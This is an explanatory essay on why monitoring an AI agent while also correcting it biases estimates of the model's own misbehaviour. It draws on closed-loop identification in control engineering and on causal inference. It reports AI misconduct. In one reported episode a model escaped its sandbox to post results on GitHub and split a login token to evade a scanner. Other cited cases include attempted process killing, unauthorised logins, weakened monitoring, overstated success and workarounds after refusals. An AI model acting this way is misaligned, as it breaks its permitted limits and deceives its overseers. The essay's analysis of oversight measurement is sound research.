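# Why monitoring an AI system you are also correcting biases what you learn about it

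## What is being measured when an AI system is watched and corrected at once?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software, reading each result before it acts again. Agents sometimes misbehave by getting around a security restriction, changing files that nobody asked them to touch, or reporting unfinished work as done. Companies that run agents therefore use a monitor, which may be a person, a program or a second model, to read the agent's actions or written reasoning and flag suspected misbehavior. A correction usually follows, meaning anything that people or software do to the system in response to what the monitor finds, from blocking one command to retraining the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment training, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment),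 blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of a single approach.

Monitoring records also serve as evidence about the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes the monitoring of internal deployment among the company's ways of measuring alignment, meaning roughly how far a model does what its developers and users intend. But the records come from a model that somebody was correcting at the time. The harm that got through depends on both the model and its safeguards, so it doesn't measure how the model would behave without them. Control engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, because they can rarely switch off a factory's controller to study the machine. Medical statisticians face it when doctors treat the sickest patients first.

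### The loop

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version for a coding agent. At each step the agent proposes a tool call, a request to run a command or use other software. A monitor gives the call a risk score. A gate compares the score with a threshold and then runs the call, ends the session, or refuses the call and lets the agent try something else. A log records some or all of the calls, scores and outcomes. Later, someone uses the log to decide whether the model is safe enough or the threshold too lax, and that decision changes the gate or the model that will produce the next log.

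Large developers use several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that begins with probes on the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders, whose job is to intervene before an incident escalates. The sooner they intervene, the less people can learn from the log about how the incident would have developed.

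Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, because the system's output helps determine its next input. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta built for its own coding agents. At fixed intervals, a second model, the monitor, reads everything the agent has done so far. If the agent has strayed from its instructions, got stuck repeating itself or kept making faulty tool calls, the monitor writes a few lines of guidance. The system adds them to the text the agent reads before its next action, so the agent's behavior from then on depends partly on the monitor.

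In an open loop, the output has no such influence. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends something close to an open loop for safety tests and calls it silent monitoring. The monitor collects its records through a one-way channel. It does not query the agent, alter its inputs or rewards, or write anything where the agent could read it, and it reports its findings only to human evaluators. The drawback, as Lu points out, is that the findings do not correct the agent. The loop can still close if the agent reaches a preset limit, because a finding can then trigger a shutdown.

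Corrections differ a good deal in speed. Blocking is the fastest, since it takes effect before the action runs, and it affects only that action. A pause for approval lasts as long as a person needs to review the action. Guidance like Wink's arrives a few steps late so that it doesn't slow the agent down, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that the agent had sometimes recovered before the guidance came. A prompt patch changes the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. It takes longer to write and roll out, and then affects all later sessions. Retraining is slower still and changes the model itself.

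One episode at OpenAI involved most of these. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model's instructions allowed it to post results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another task, a scanner blocked its use of a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it while the program ran. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads whole sessions and can pause them, before restoring limited access.

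Several weeks later, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. That is good news for the people working alongside the model, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about the model itself. Either a better-behaved model or a model with unchanged inclinations behind stronger safeguards would produce the same record.

### Attempts, harms and three rates

A measured rate of misbehavior depends on whether it counts attempts or only completed harms. OpenAI tested its rebuilt safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, and listed some of the actions that the safeguards missed. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried to log in to computing resources belonging to other employees and failed. Both count as attempts,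 but not as harms of the kind the model was about to cause. Zhao and colleagues count a harm only when the violation has executed. Either convention is defensible, but a rate is close to useless to readers who don't know which one was used.

Three rates matter for what follows.

- The **uncorrected rate** is the share of sessions in which the same model, on the same traffic, would misbehave if no correction were applied. It can count attempts or completed harms.
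- The **residual rate** is the share of sessions in which the model completes some misbehavior although correction is in force.
- The **flag rate** is the share of sessions that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions. The model tries to misbehave in 1,000 of them, and the other 99,000 are clean. The monitor flags 800 of the 1,000 attempts and 1,980 of the clean sessions. The system blocks every flagged act.

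| | Flagged and blocked | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an attempt | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clean sessions | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| All sessions | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for monitors, defines the two rates that describe this monitor. The miss rate is the share of misbehavior cases that the monitor misses, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags, here 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. Because clean cases are so much more common, fewer than three in ten flags are correct even at this low false alarm rate.

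The flag rate is 2.78% and the attempt rate is 1%. The residual rate is at most 0.2%, since only the 200 missed attempts can end in harm and some of those may fail on their own, as the command that timed out did. The example also assumes that no session contains more than one attempt and that the safeguards do not affect whether the model makes one. Under these assumptions, which may not hold for real agents, 1% is also the uncorrected rate, counted in attempts.

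An attempt rate of 1% is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research group Transluce, used model-based judges to read thousands of real transcripts. In SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, the judges found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, and severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own traffic, with more than 3,600 sessions for each measure, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Because rates can differ this much, a model's misbehavior rate is meaningful only for a particular body of work, which is why the definition of the uncorrected rate includes the words "on the same traffic".

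### Estimand, bias and potential outcome

Statisticians call the quantity that someone sets out to learn the estimand, and they prefer to define it in writing before anyone works with the data. The definition has to be more specific than "How often does this model misbehave?" An adequate version is "In what share of these 100,000 sessions would the model have completed some misbehavior if nobody had corrected it?"

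An estimate can miss its estimand through sampling error or through bias. Sampling error comes from which sessions happened to occur, and it shrinks as the data grow. Bias remains however much data one collects. In the example, suppose that all 200 missed attempts succeed and that somebody finds every one of them. The residual rate calculated from the log is then 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17% to 0.23%. Ten million sessions in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 0.197% and 0.203%. This is an excellent estimate of the residual rate, but it is too low by a factor of five as an estimate of the uncorrected rate, and the extra data only make that wrong figure look more certain. Whether an estimate is biased therefore depends on the estimand.

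The flag rate, by contrast, is too high, at nearly three times the true attempt rate, and it also depends on how the monitor is tuned. If an engineer retunes the monitor and halves its false alarms, the flag rate drops from 2.78% to 1.79% even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. If attempts double to 2,000, the flag rate rises only to 3.56%, an increase of about 28%. Someone watching a dashboard could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the model and the rise for noise.

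What would have happened without correction is a potential outcome, an idea that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies to the automated scores that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use. Each case has one potential outcome for every decision that could have been made about it. For an agent session, Y(0) is the outcome with correction off and Y(1) is the outcome with correction on, where 1 means completed harm and 0 means none. The uncorrected rate, counted in harms, is the average of Y(0) over all sessions, and the residual rate is the average of Y(1). The difference between the two averages is the harm that correction prevented. Each session runs either with correction or without it, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same session. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

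In the 800 sessions with a blocked attempt, Y(1) is 0, but Y(0) is unknown because the log doesn't show whether the attempt would have succeeded. If no attempt ever fails by itself, the uncorrected rate of harm is 1%, the residual rate is 0.2%, and blocking prevented harm in 0.8% of sessions. If a quarter of both the blocked and the missed attempts fail by themselves, those figures fall to 0.75%, 0.15% and 0.6%.

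Measuring what a safeguard prevented or introduced requires records of runs without it as well as runs with it. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares the two for a guardrail on coding agents. Three reviewers compared 300 guarded executions with a baseline without the guardrail. They found 129 in which the guardrail had prevented an abnormal action that occurred in the baseline, and seven in which it had introduced an abnormal behavior absent from the baseline, so Y(1) can also be worse than Y(0).

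### Which decision needs which rate

People who use the system today are exposed to the residual rate. The log is the right place to look for it because it covers their actual sessions, under the safeguards now in place. The 200 missed cases are in that log too, but someone still has to find them among the 97,220 unflagged sessions, usually through random audits.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The uncorrected rate measures a propensity of the model. Suppose a second model attempts misbehavior in 4% of sessions, behind a monitor that catches 95% of attempts. Its residual rate is at most 0.2%, the same as in the earlier example, though it makes four times as many attempts. Users have no reason to prefer either system as it stands, but a manager deciding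 which model may work with less supervision has a very good reason to prefer the first.

Deciding whether to remove a safeguard also requires the uncorrected rate, which here is the rate of harm without the safeguard. In the example, harm is rare because of the monitor, and without it the rate could rise from 0.2% to 1%, so the low rate is not a reason to remove the monitor. Zhao and colleagues use a toy session of four calls that score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, recorded under a gate that lets every call run. A new gate that ends the session at any score above 0.94 would have stopped it at the third call. The log covers everything up to that point, so it can be used to work out what the stricter gate would have done, provided that it also records when any harm occurred. The stricter gate would have prevented harm at the fourth call but not at the second. Where the timing was missing, the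 highest harm rate that they could not rule out rose by as much as two and a half times.

It is harder to predict what an agent would do under a looser gate from a log recorded under a stricter one. If the strict gate had been in place from the start, the log would end at the third call and could not show the fourth. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise deployers to log under the most permissive gate that is still safe. Even then, the log can be insufficient for evaluating a stricter gate if that gate refuses a call and lets the agent try again. A log of 7,200 sessions was not enough to evaluate either of two such gates because it contained no refusals, and so did not show what the agent does after one. Their method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the new gate.

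Reusing a model or a safeguard elsewhere raises the same difficulty. If a second company uses the example's model with a monitor that catches only half of all attempts, it should expect up to 0.5% of its sessions to end in harm. It can calculate that from the 1% attempt rate and its own miss rate, but not from the first company's 0.2%. Liu and colleagues argue that a risk score averaged over past interventions becomes unreliable when the interventions change, whereas one defined for a stated intervention, or for none, remains more reliable. For agents, the traffic also has to be similar, as the gap between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions shows.

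Deployment logs seldom contain the uncorrected sessions needed to settle such questions. Lu notes that controls stay on in deployment, whereas evaluators sometimes relax selected safeguards, with an outer containment still in place, to see behavior those safeguards would suppress. Meta's Wink is a partial exception because Nanda and colleagues withheld correction from a random subset of live traffic. The detector flagged 18.61% of its checks in that subset, against 15.14% where guidance followed a flag. Both are rates of flags, so they include the detector's mistakes.

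Correction distorts the evidence about an uncorrected model in four ways. Reviewers look mostly at sessions the monitor flagged, so they leave most of the others unlabeled and don't count the monitor's misses among them. Blocking an attempt prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was going to do harm. An agent that has been refused or given guidance may act differently afterwards, which makes the rest of its record a poor guide to what it would have done without correction. Patches and retraining change the system between measurements, so a rate pooled over several months may not describe any model that ever ran.

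## Why does feedback make ordinary estimates wrong?

Control engineers call the general problem behind these distortions closed-loop identification, which means estimating how a system behaves from data collected while a controller is steering it. They call the system, such as a boiler or distillation column, the plant. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, lecture slides from Linköping University, gives three reasons why engineers often can't switch the controller off: the plant may be unstable without control, a special experiment may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the system. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, adds safety as a fourth reason, which is also why companies leave the safeguards on around an AI agent.

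A thermostat runs the heating hard on a cold day and barely at all on a mild one, so the room stays at about the same temperature. Anyone who compared the heating with the room temperature would find almost no relationship, and might conclude that the heating does nothing. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this kind for 1,000 seconds while a disturbance varied at random. The controller's action directly affected the variable under control, yet the correlation between the two was 0.002. The correlation between the action and the disturbance was −0.999, even though the controller measured only the variable it was controlling.

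### How large the error is

The error is easiest to work out in a model where everything happens at the same instant:

y = θu + v

u = r − ky

Here u is the input to the plant and y is its output, both measured as departures from their averages. The disturbance v is everything else that affects the output. The analyst wants to estimate θ, the change in output per unit of input. The controller counteracts changes in the output with strength k. The outside signal r is the part of the input that somebody sets without regard to the output or the disturbance. In a heated room, u would be the heating, y the temperature, v the weather, and r a schedule of heating changes that an engineer drew up in advance.

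Solving the two equations together gives

y = (θr + v) / (1 + kθ)

u = (r − kv) / (1 + kθ)

The problem is in the second line, where the disturbance v appears in the input with a minus sign because the controller reacts to v's effect on the output.

Least squares, the standard way to fit a line through data, estimates θ by dividing the covariance of u and y (a measure of how far they vary together) by the variance of u. That works only if the input has no correlation with the disturbance. Write R for the variance of r and V for the variance of v. Since r and v are independent, the covariance of u and y is (θR − kV) / (1 + kθ)², and the variance of u is (R + k²V) / (1 + kθ)². The common factor cancels, so with enough data the estimate tends to

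(θR − kV) / (R + k²V)

If θ is 2, k is 1 and the two variances are equal, this comes to 0.5, a quarter of the true value. More data only brings the estimate closer to 0.5.

The formula is a weighted average of θ and −1/k. The weight on θ is the share of the input's variance that comes from the outside signal, R / (R + k²V). The rest is on −1/k, which depends on the controller, not the plant. With θ = 2 and equal variances, a stronger controller has the following effect.

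| Controller strength k | Share of input variance from the outside signal | Least squares tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 100% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 6% | −0.12 |

At k = 2 the input appears to have no effect, and at k = 4 the estimate has the wrong sign. If there is no outside signal, u is exactly −ky, so every data point lies on a line with slope −1/k. The controller determines that slope, so it doesn't measure the input's effect, though an analyst could easily take the perfect fit as a good sign.

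The first example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) covers methods, such as correlation analysis, that don't specify which signal causes which. Applied directly to the input and output of a simple feedback loop, these methods yield the inverse of the feedback, as several earlier authors had pointed out. Kennaway's near-zero correlation is a related failure. It takes a different form because his controller adds up errors over time instead of reacting to each one in proportion.

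Real plants respond differently to slow and fast changes, so engineers usually describe them frequency by frequency. Enqvist gives the limit of the standard estimate at each frequency, which reduces to the formula above if the plant and controller are plain numbers. (His slide has a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation gives a plus, which also appears in his expression for the power of the input a few slides earlier.) The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) also shows that, for models fitted without an estimate of the noise, the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller when the noise is large compared with the outside signal.

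### An outside signal as an instrument

The outside signal also offers a way to get θ right. Taking the covariance of each term in y = θu + v with r gives

cov(y, r) = θ cov(u, r) + cov(v, r)

The last term is zero because whoever set r paid no attention to v. So θ equals cov(y, r) / cov(u, r). In the example with θ = 2 and k = 1, cov(y, r) is two-thirds of R and cov(u, r) is one-third of R, so their ratio is 2, the true value of θ.

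Statisticians call r an instrument, meaning that it changes the input, is unrelated to the disturbance, and affects the output only through the input. An engineer can confirm the first condition from the data, but checking the other two requires knowing where r came from, so an engineer would rather generate r than look for an instrument in old records.

The ratio does not include the controller's strength k, so the analyst does not need to know it. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) extends the idea to linear plants, including unstable ones. The controller can be unknown and nonlinear, as long as it responds only to past outputs. The method adds a known random signal to the controller's commands and uses that signal as the instrument. Apart from some smaller terms, the error bound shrinks with the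 square root of the number of observations. However, a controller can keep a plant stable and still leave the instrument weak (only loosely related to the input), in which case the estimate needs more data.

In the simple model, the controller cancels two-thirds of whatever the engineer adds, so only one-third of r reaches the plant. The standard error is therefore three times what the same signal would give on an uncontrolled plant, and the engineer needs nine times as many observations to make up for it. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) derives the general version, in which accuracy is poor at exactly the frequencies where control works well. A larger outside signal would help, but *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures* (Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein, 2018) notes that it also disrupts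 the loop's performance.

### Direct, indirect and joint approaches

Gustavsson and colleagues distinguish three ways to identify a plant under feedback, and engineers still use their terms. The direct approach uses only the recorded inputs and outputs, treats them as if there were no feedback, and requires no knowledge of the controller. It gave 0.5 instead of 2 in the simple model, but in that model the input depends on the disturbance at the same instant, which is unusual. Most real loops contain a delay, and then the direct approach can work.

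Suppose the output depends on the previous input, so that y(t) = θu(t−1) + v(t). If the disturbance is fresh noise at every step, it is uncorrelated with the previous input, and least squares gives the right θ despite the feedback. But most disturbances persist. Suppose half of each disturbance carries over to the next step, and its standard deviation is five times that of the outside signal, which the engineer draws afresh at each step. With θ still at 2 and k set to 0.25, since a delayed loop with k = 1 would be unstable, least squares tends to about 1.03. Adding the previous output and the input before last to the regression corrects this. The regression can then subtract the part of the disturbance that carried over, leaving only fresh noise, and the coefficient on the previous input tends to 2 again.

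A noise model describes how the disturbance behaves over time. Enqvist gives two conditions under which the direct approach is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the truth as the data grow. The data must be informative, for example because the outside signal varies enough, and the model must be flexible enough to describe both the plant and the noise. He illustrates the second condition with 10,000 samples from a plant under feedback. A model with the correct form for the plant but a simplified form for the noise gave a biased estimate, while one with the correct form for both gave an accurate estimate. In an open loop, the simplified noise model would not have caused this bias.

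When the noise model is wrong, the squared bias of the direct approach at a given frequency is

|B|² = (λ / Φ) × (Φₑ / Φ) × |H₀ − H|²

where λ is the variance of the fresh noise, Φ is the power of the input, Φₑ is the part of that power that comes from noise passing through the feedback, H₀ is the true noise model and H is the assumed one. The bias is small if any of the three factors is small: if the noise is weak compared with the input, if feedback contributes little of the input, or if the noise model is nearly right. An engineer who adds enough outside signal to double the input's power, with everything else unchanged, halves both of the first two factors and therefore halves the bias.

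In the indirect approach, the engineer estimates how the whole loop responds to the outside signal r, then works back to the plant. The first step is an ordinary open-loop problem because r does not depend on the output. In the example, the output rises by two-thirds of a unit for each unit of r. If T is that response, then θ = T / (1 − kT), which gives 2. This calculation needs the exact value of k. An engineer who believed k was 1.1 would get 2.5, so a 10% error in k becomes a 25% error in θ. Enqvist warns that a written description of the controller may leave out features such as saturation, where the controller has reached its limit.

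In the joint input-output approach, the engineer treats the input and output as two results of the same outside signal, r. Each unit of r raises the output by two-thirds and the input by one-third, and dividing the output's rise by the input's gives 2. In this simple case, the calculation is the same as in the instrumental-variable method. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller's strength, though most versions of the approach require a record of the outside signal.

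Forssell and Ljung's survey, *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), places the common methods in one framework, prediction-error identification, which chooses the model that forecasts the next output with the smallest errors. Most of the methods are different ways of writing down the plant and the noise within that framework. *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification* (Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof, 2000) shows that, in the limit of large models and long records, the direct method and the indirect ones it examines have the same variance, and only the part of the input that originates in the outside signal reduces it. The direct method reaches this variance only if both the plant model and the noise model can be exactly right, while the indirect methods require this only of the plant model. Enqvist nevertheless lists higher variance as a typical drawback of the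 indirect and joint approaches, and Gevers and colleagues accept that their limiting case may hide differences between methods.

Closed-loop data can be better than open-loop data. Gustavsson and colleagues found a simple case in which the best closed-loop experiment beat every open-loop one when there was a cap on how much the output could vary. Gevers and colleagues note that closed-loop experiments can also be better for designing a new controller. By analogy, closed-loop data may work well for improving a monitor, even if they don't work well for estimating the uncorrected rate.

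### Translating the terms to AI oversight

AI safety researchers already borrow some vocabulary from control engineering. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) introduces monitoring and intervention using the engineering sense of control, which means managing a system's behavior despite disturbances, often in a feedback loop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the model as one component of a larger system that also contains monitors and guardrails. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes studies that analyze the language model itself as a dynamical system, with external controllers that monitor its outputs and send corrective signals.

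| Control engineering | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Plant | The model, with the software and tools through which it acts |
| Output | What the model does, including any misbehavior |
| Controller | The monitor, the gate and the people who act on flags |
| Input | What reaches the model, including any correction |
| Disturbance | Features of the task or user that make misbehavior more or less likely |
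| Outside signal | Changes in correction that have nothing to do with the model's behavior or the riskiness of the task |

The last row is often empty because people correct an agent when they see a reason to. Randomly withholding correction would fill it. A monitor outage might also fill it, if the outage is unrelated to the traffic. An outage on an unusually busy day is more doubtful, since the work may also be unusual that day.

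The bias carries over too. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 agent sessions would end in harm without correction. Of the 100,000 sessions, 20,000 involve risky work, such as changing access permissions, and 4% of these would end in harm. The other 80,000 are routine, and 0.25% of these would end in harm. The only correction is a written warning to the agent, which halves the chance of harm in either kind of session. The monitor sends it in 90% of the risky sessions and 5% of the routine ones.

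| | Sessions | Harms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sent | 22,000 | 365 | 1.66% |
| No warning | 78,000 | 270 | 0.35% |

The warning halves the chance of harm, but in these figures it seems to make harm almost five times as likely. Estimating the uncorrected rate of harm from the sessions without a warning gives about a third of the true value. Medical statisticians call this problem confounding by indication, and they face it when the sickest patients are the most likely to be treated.

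The direct approach would be to compare sessions with similar risk. Among risky sessions, the rate of harm is 2% with the warning and 4% without it, which correctly shows the warning's effect. An analyst can make this comparison only if the log records everything that affected both the danger of harm and the monitor's decision. That record serves the same purpose as the noise model, and if it is incomplete, some bias remains.

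The indirect approach corresponds to working back from the residual rate to the uncorrected rate. In the earlier example with blocking, 0.2% of sessions ended in harm and the monitor missed 20% of attempts. Under the assumptions made there, dividing 0.2% by 20% gives the uncorrected rate of 1%. As with the engineer's k, this estimate depends on knowing the controller. If the true miss rate were 10%, the same residual rate would imply an uncorrected rate of 2%, and the residual rate alone would not reveal the mistake.

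### Where the analogy breaks down

Some of the differences favor the overseers. An automated gate is software, so its log can hold the exact score, threshold and decision for every action, whereas a factory engineer may have to guess at the details of an old controller. This especially helps the direct approach. If the decision to correct depends only on the monitor's score, comparing sessions with the same score removes the confounding. But under a fixed threshold, all sessions with the same score receive the same treatment, so there are no corrected and uncorrected sessions to compare at any given score. Human reviewers are harder to handle because they may act on impressions they never write down.

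Unlike a factory, a model can also be copied, so developers can rerun a recorded session in a sandbox with correction off. This lets them come close to seeing both potential outcomes for one case, with and without correction. But the user's next reply and the state of outside systems are much harder to reproduce than the model.

The mathematics transfers less well, because the formulas above assume that quantities vary continuously and that effects are proportional to their causes. Misbehavior and most corrections either happen or don't, with a sharp threshold between the two. Misbehavior is also rare. At an attempt rate of 1%, 100 sessions have a better than one-in-three chance of containing no attempt, while an engineer's sensor gives a usable reading at every instant. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that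 for nonlinear plants its indirect method removes the largest part of the feedback bias but not all of it, and that the method is guaranteed to converge on the truth only in the linear case.

There is also no single θ to find. In the example with warnings, an instrument would recover the effect on sessions whose treatment it changes. The warning prevents harm in 1.66% of the 22,000 sessions that ordinarily get one. If the monitor warned the agent in every session, the average benefit would be only 0.5 percentage points, because most sessions are routine and have little harm to prevent. Both figures are correct, but a reader could easily mistake the first for the second. Comparing randomly chosen groups of sessions still works without assuming linearity, but the overseer loses the engineer's ability to calculate, from one controller's data, how the plant would behave under another.

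The most serious difference is that an AI agent may reason about its controller, whereas a boiler responds to fuel the same way with or without a thermostat. An agent can read a refusal, infer what triggered it and try something else, as OpenAI's long-running model did with the blocked login token. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) considers AI systems that act as controllers and can change their own strategies, tools and even objectives while the loop is running. Such an agent is a difficult plant to measure because it can change during the measurement.

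In the notation of the simple model, θ would then depend on k. Suppose θ is 2 while the controller runs at strength 1, but would be 3 without the controller. A good instrument, used with the controller running, gives 2, which is an unbiased estimate of how the plant behaves under its present controller. More data from the same loop would not change the estimate to 3. For an agent, the error could be in either direction. A model that behaves well because it expects to be caught would behave worse without the monitor, whereas one that keeps looking for a way around each refusal makes some attempts it would not have made if left alone.

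## Why does a tightly corrected system reveal so little about itself?

An instrumental variable or an accurate noise model can remove the bias that feedback causes, but only if the input varied enough. An engineer who has records of a heating system at only one setting can't use them to predict what another setting would do. Feedback makes this problem harder to spot, because an input that varies a great deal may still vary only in response to the output.

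### Persistent excitation

An input is persistently exciting if it varies enough, in enough independent ways, to determine a plant's unknown parameters. To check whether it does so to order n, engineers take the n most recent inputs at each time step,

φ(t) = [u(t), u(t−1), …, u(t−n+1)]ᵀ

multiply each entry by itself and by every other entry to get an n × n table, and average the tables over all N steps of the record:

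R = (1/N) Σ φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

R is usually called the covariance matrix of the lagged inputs, though the average input isn't always subtracted first. The input is persistently exciting of order n if R converges to a nonsingular matrix as the record grows. If that limit is singular, some weighted sum of the lagged inputs, with weights that aren't all zero, is zero at practically every step. Adding those weights to the plant's parameters then leaves the predictions at those steps unchanged.

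Suppose the output depends on the last two inputs, so that y(t) = b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2), and the input is always 1. All four entries of R are then 1, so R is singular. If the output is always 3, we know that b₁ and b₂ add up to 3, but they could be 2 and 1, 3 and 0, or 10 and −7, and we couldn't tell which even after a million more readings. If a coin toss instead sets the input to 1 or −1 at each step, R tends to a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and we can find both parameters by least squares.

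The textbook *Adaptive Control* shows that a sum of n/2 sine waves at different frequencies is also persistently exciting of order n. Each wave provides two facts about the plant, how much it amplifies that frequency and how far it delays it. A signal with some power at every frequency is persistently exciting of any order.

Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, simulated a plant with six unknown parameters and fed it two sine waves, one fewer than it needed. The error in the estimated parameters stopped shrinking well before it reached zero. When they added random noise to the input, the estimates converged on the true values. The prediction error doesn't reveal this problem. Without measurement noise, it shrinks to zero whether or not the input is exciting, because the estimator only has to predict the outputs that this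 particular input produces. Oveissi and Goel therefore reject using the prediction error to decide when to stop adding noise. They tie the noise to the estimator's measure of its remaining uncertainty and let the noise fade more slowly than that measure does.

### Three plants with the same record

A controller can leave the data short of information even when the input never sits still. Gustavsson and colleagues give a small example in which the output depends on its own last value, the last input and fresh noise e, while the controller sets the input in proportion to the output:

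y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = g·y(t)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

y(t) = (bg − a)·y(t−1) + e(t)

The record therefore determines bg − a, the share of the output that carries over from one step to the next, and nothing more about a or b. For any number γ, replacing a with a + γg and b with b + γ fits the record exactly as well as the true values. If a is −0.9, b is 1 and g is −0.4, then bg − a is 0.5, so half of the output carries over. The table compares that plant (the middle row) with two others that fit the same record.

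| γ | a | b | Carry-over at g = −0.4 | Carry-over at g = −0.5 | Carry-over with no controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The plant in the top row settles down by itself, and the controller has no effect on it. The output of the plant in the bottom row would grow by 30% at every step if the engineer switched the controller off. The engineer could safely remove the controller from only the first plant, yet under g = −0.4 their records are the same.

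Gustavsson and colleagues stress that knowing g does not help here. An engineer who knows g can list all the pairs that fit but cannot choose among them. The indirect approach used a known controller successfully, but it also had an outside signal, which this loop lacks.

The engineer can identify the plant by trying a second controller. When g changes from −0.4 to −0.5, the carry-over falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the true plant, so b must be 1 and a must be −0.9. This doesn't require switching off or weakening the controller. A weaker setting would also distinguish the three plants, but at g = −0.1 the output of the plant in the bottom row would grow by 10% a step, and the engineer doesn't yet know whether they have that plant.

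The same paper's general rule is that, without an outside signal, the number of different controllers must be at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs, and each must run for a non-negligible share of the time. With one input and one output, two controllers are enough. Gustavsson and colleagues suggest switching controllers when an added signal would disturb the plant's output too much, since finding two acceptable controllers may be easier than finding one good enough to absorb the disturbance.

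Some loops are more informative than this one. Mišković, Karimi and colleagues note in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems* that a sufficiently complex controller can make a plant identifiable without any outside signal, because the noise then supplies the variation, though the record may have to be unreasonably long. They also prove that, for the linear plants they study, exciting a second reference input never makes the estimates less accurate and usually improves them. Gustavsson and colleagues credit Bohlin with the point that nobody can tell from the data afterwards whether a given loop is informative, since that depends on facts about the plant, such as how many past values matter, that an engineer has to know beforehand.

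### Two models with the same harm rate

A company that counts only completed harms is in much the same position. Write p for the share of sessions in which the model would attempt something harmful, and c for the share of attempts that the monitor catches and the system blocks. If every missed attempt succeeds, the residual rate is

p(1 − c)

The earlier example, with a 1% attempt rate and a monitor that catches 80% of attempts, gave a residual rate of 0.2%. A model with a 0.4% attempt rate and a monitor that catches 50% would give the same residual rate.

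The number of flags may not distinguish the two either. The first monitor flagged 2,780 of 100,000 sessions. The other would flag 200 attempts, and a false alarm rate of 2.6% would bring its total to about the same number. Somebody would have to read the flagged sessions to notice the difference.

The company knows the gate's threshold exactly, but this helps no more than knowing g did. The company needs to know c, which depends on how this monitor scores this model's attempts.

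The counterpart of the second controller is a random sample of sessions in which the monitor keeps recording but nobody acts on its flags, so c is zero. In a sample of 10,000 sessions, the company should expect about 100 harms if the attempt rate is 1% and about 40 if it is 0.4%, a difference too large to be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000, it should expect about ten or four, and random variation could easily hide the difference. With either sample size, the company has to let those harms happen or find somewhere to run the sessions where they do no damage.

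Trying a different threshold instead would be less useful. The engineer could compare two tight controllers because b was the same under both, but each new threshold has its own unknown c, so the company would gain one equation and one more unknown. Switching the response off adds an equation without adding an unknown, provided that the model makes the same attempts either way.

### Overlap

Statisticians use a condition similar to persistent excitation, called overlap or positivity, which requires that every kind of case has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book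 a follow-up appointment. If every patient above a certain risk gets an appointment, no amount of data from that hospital can show how those patients would have fared without it.

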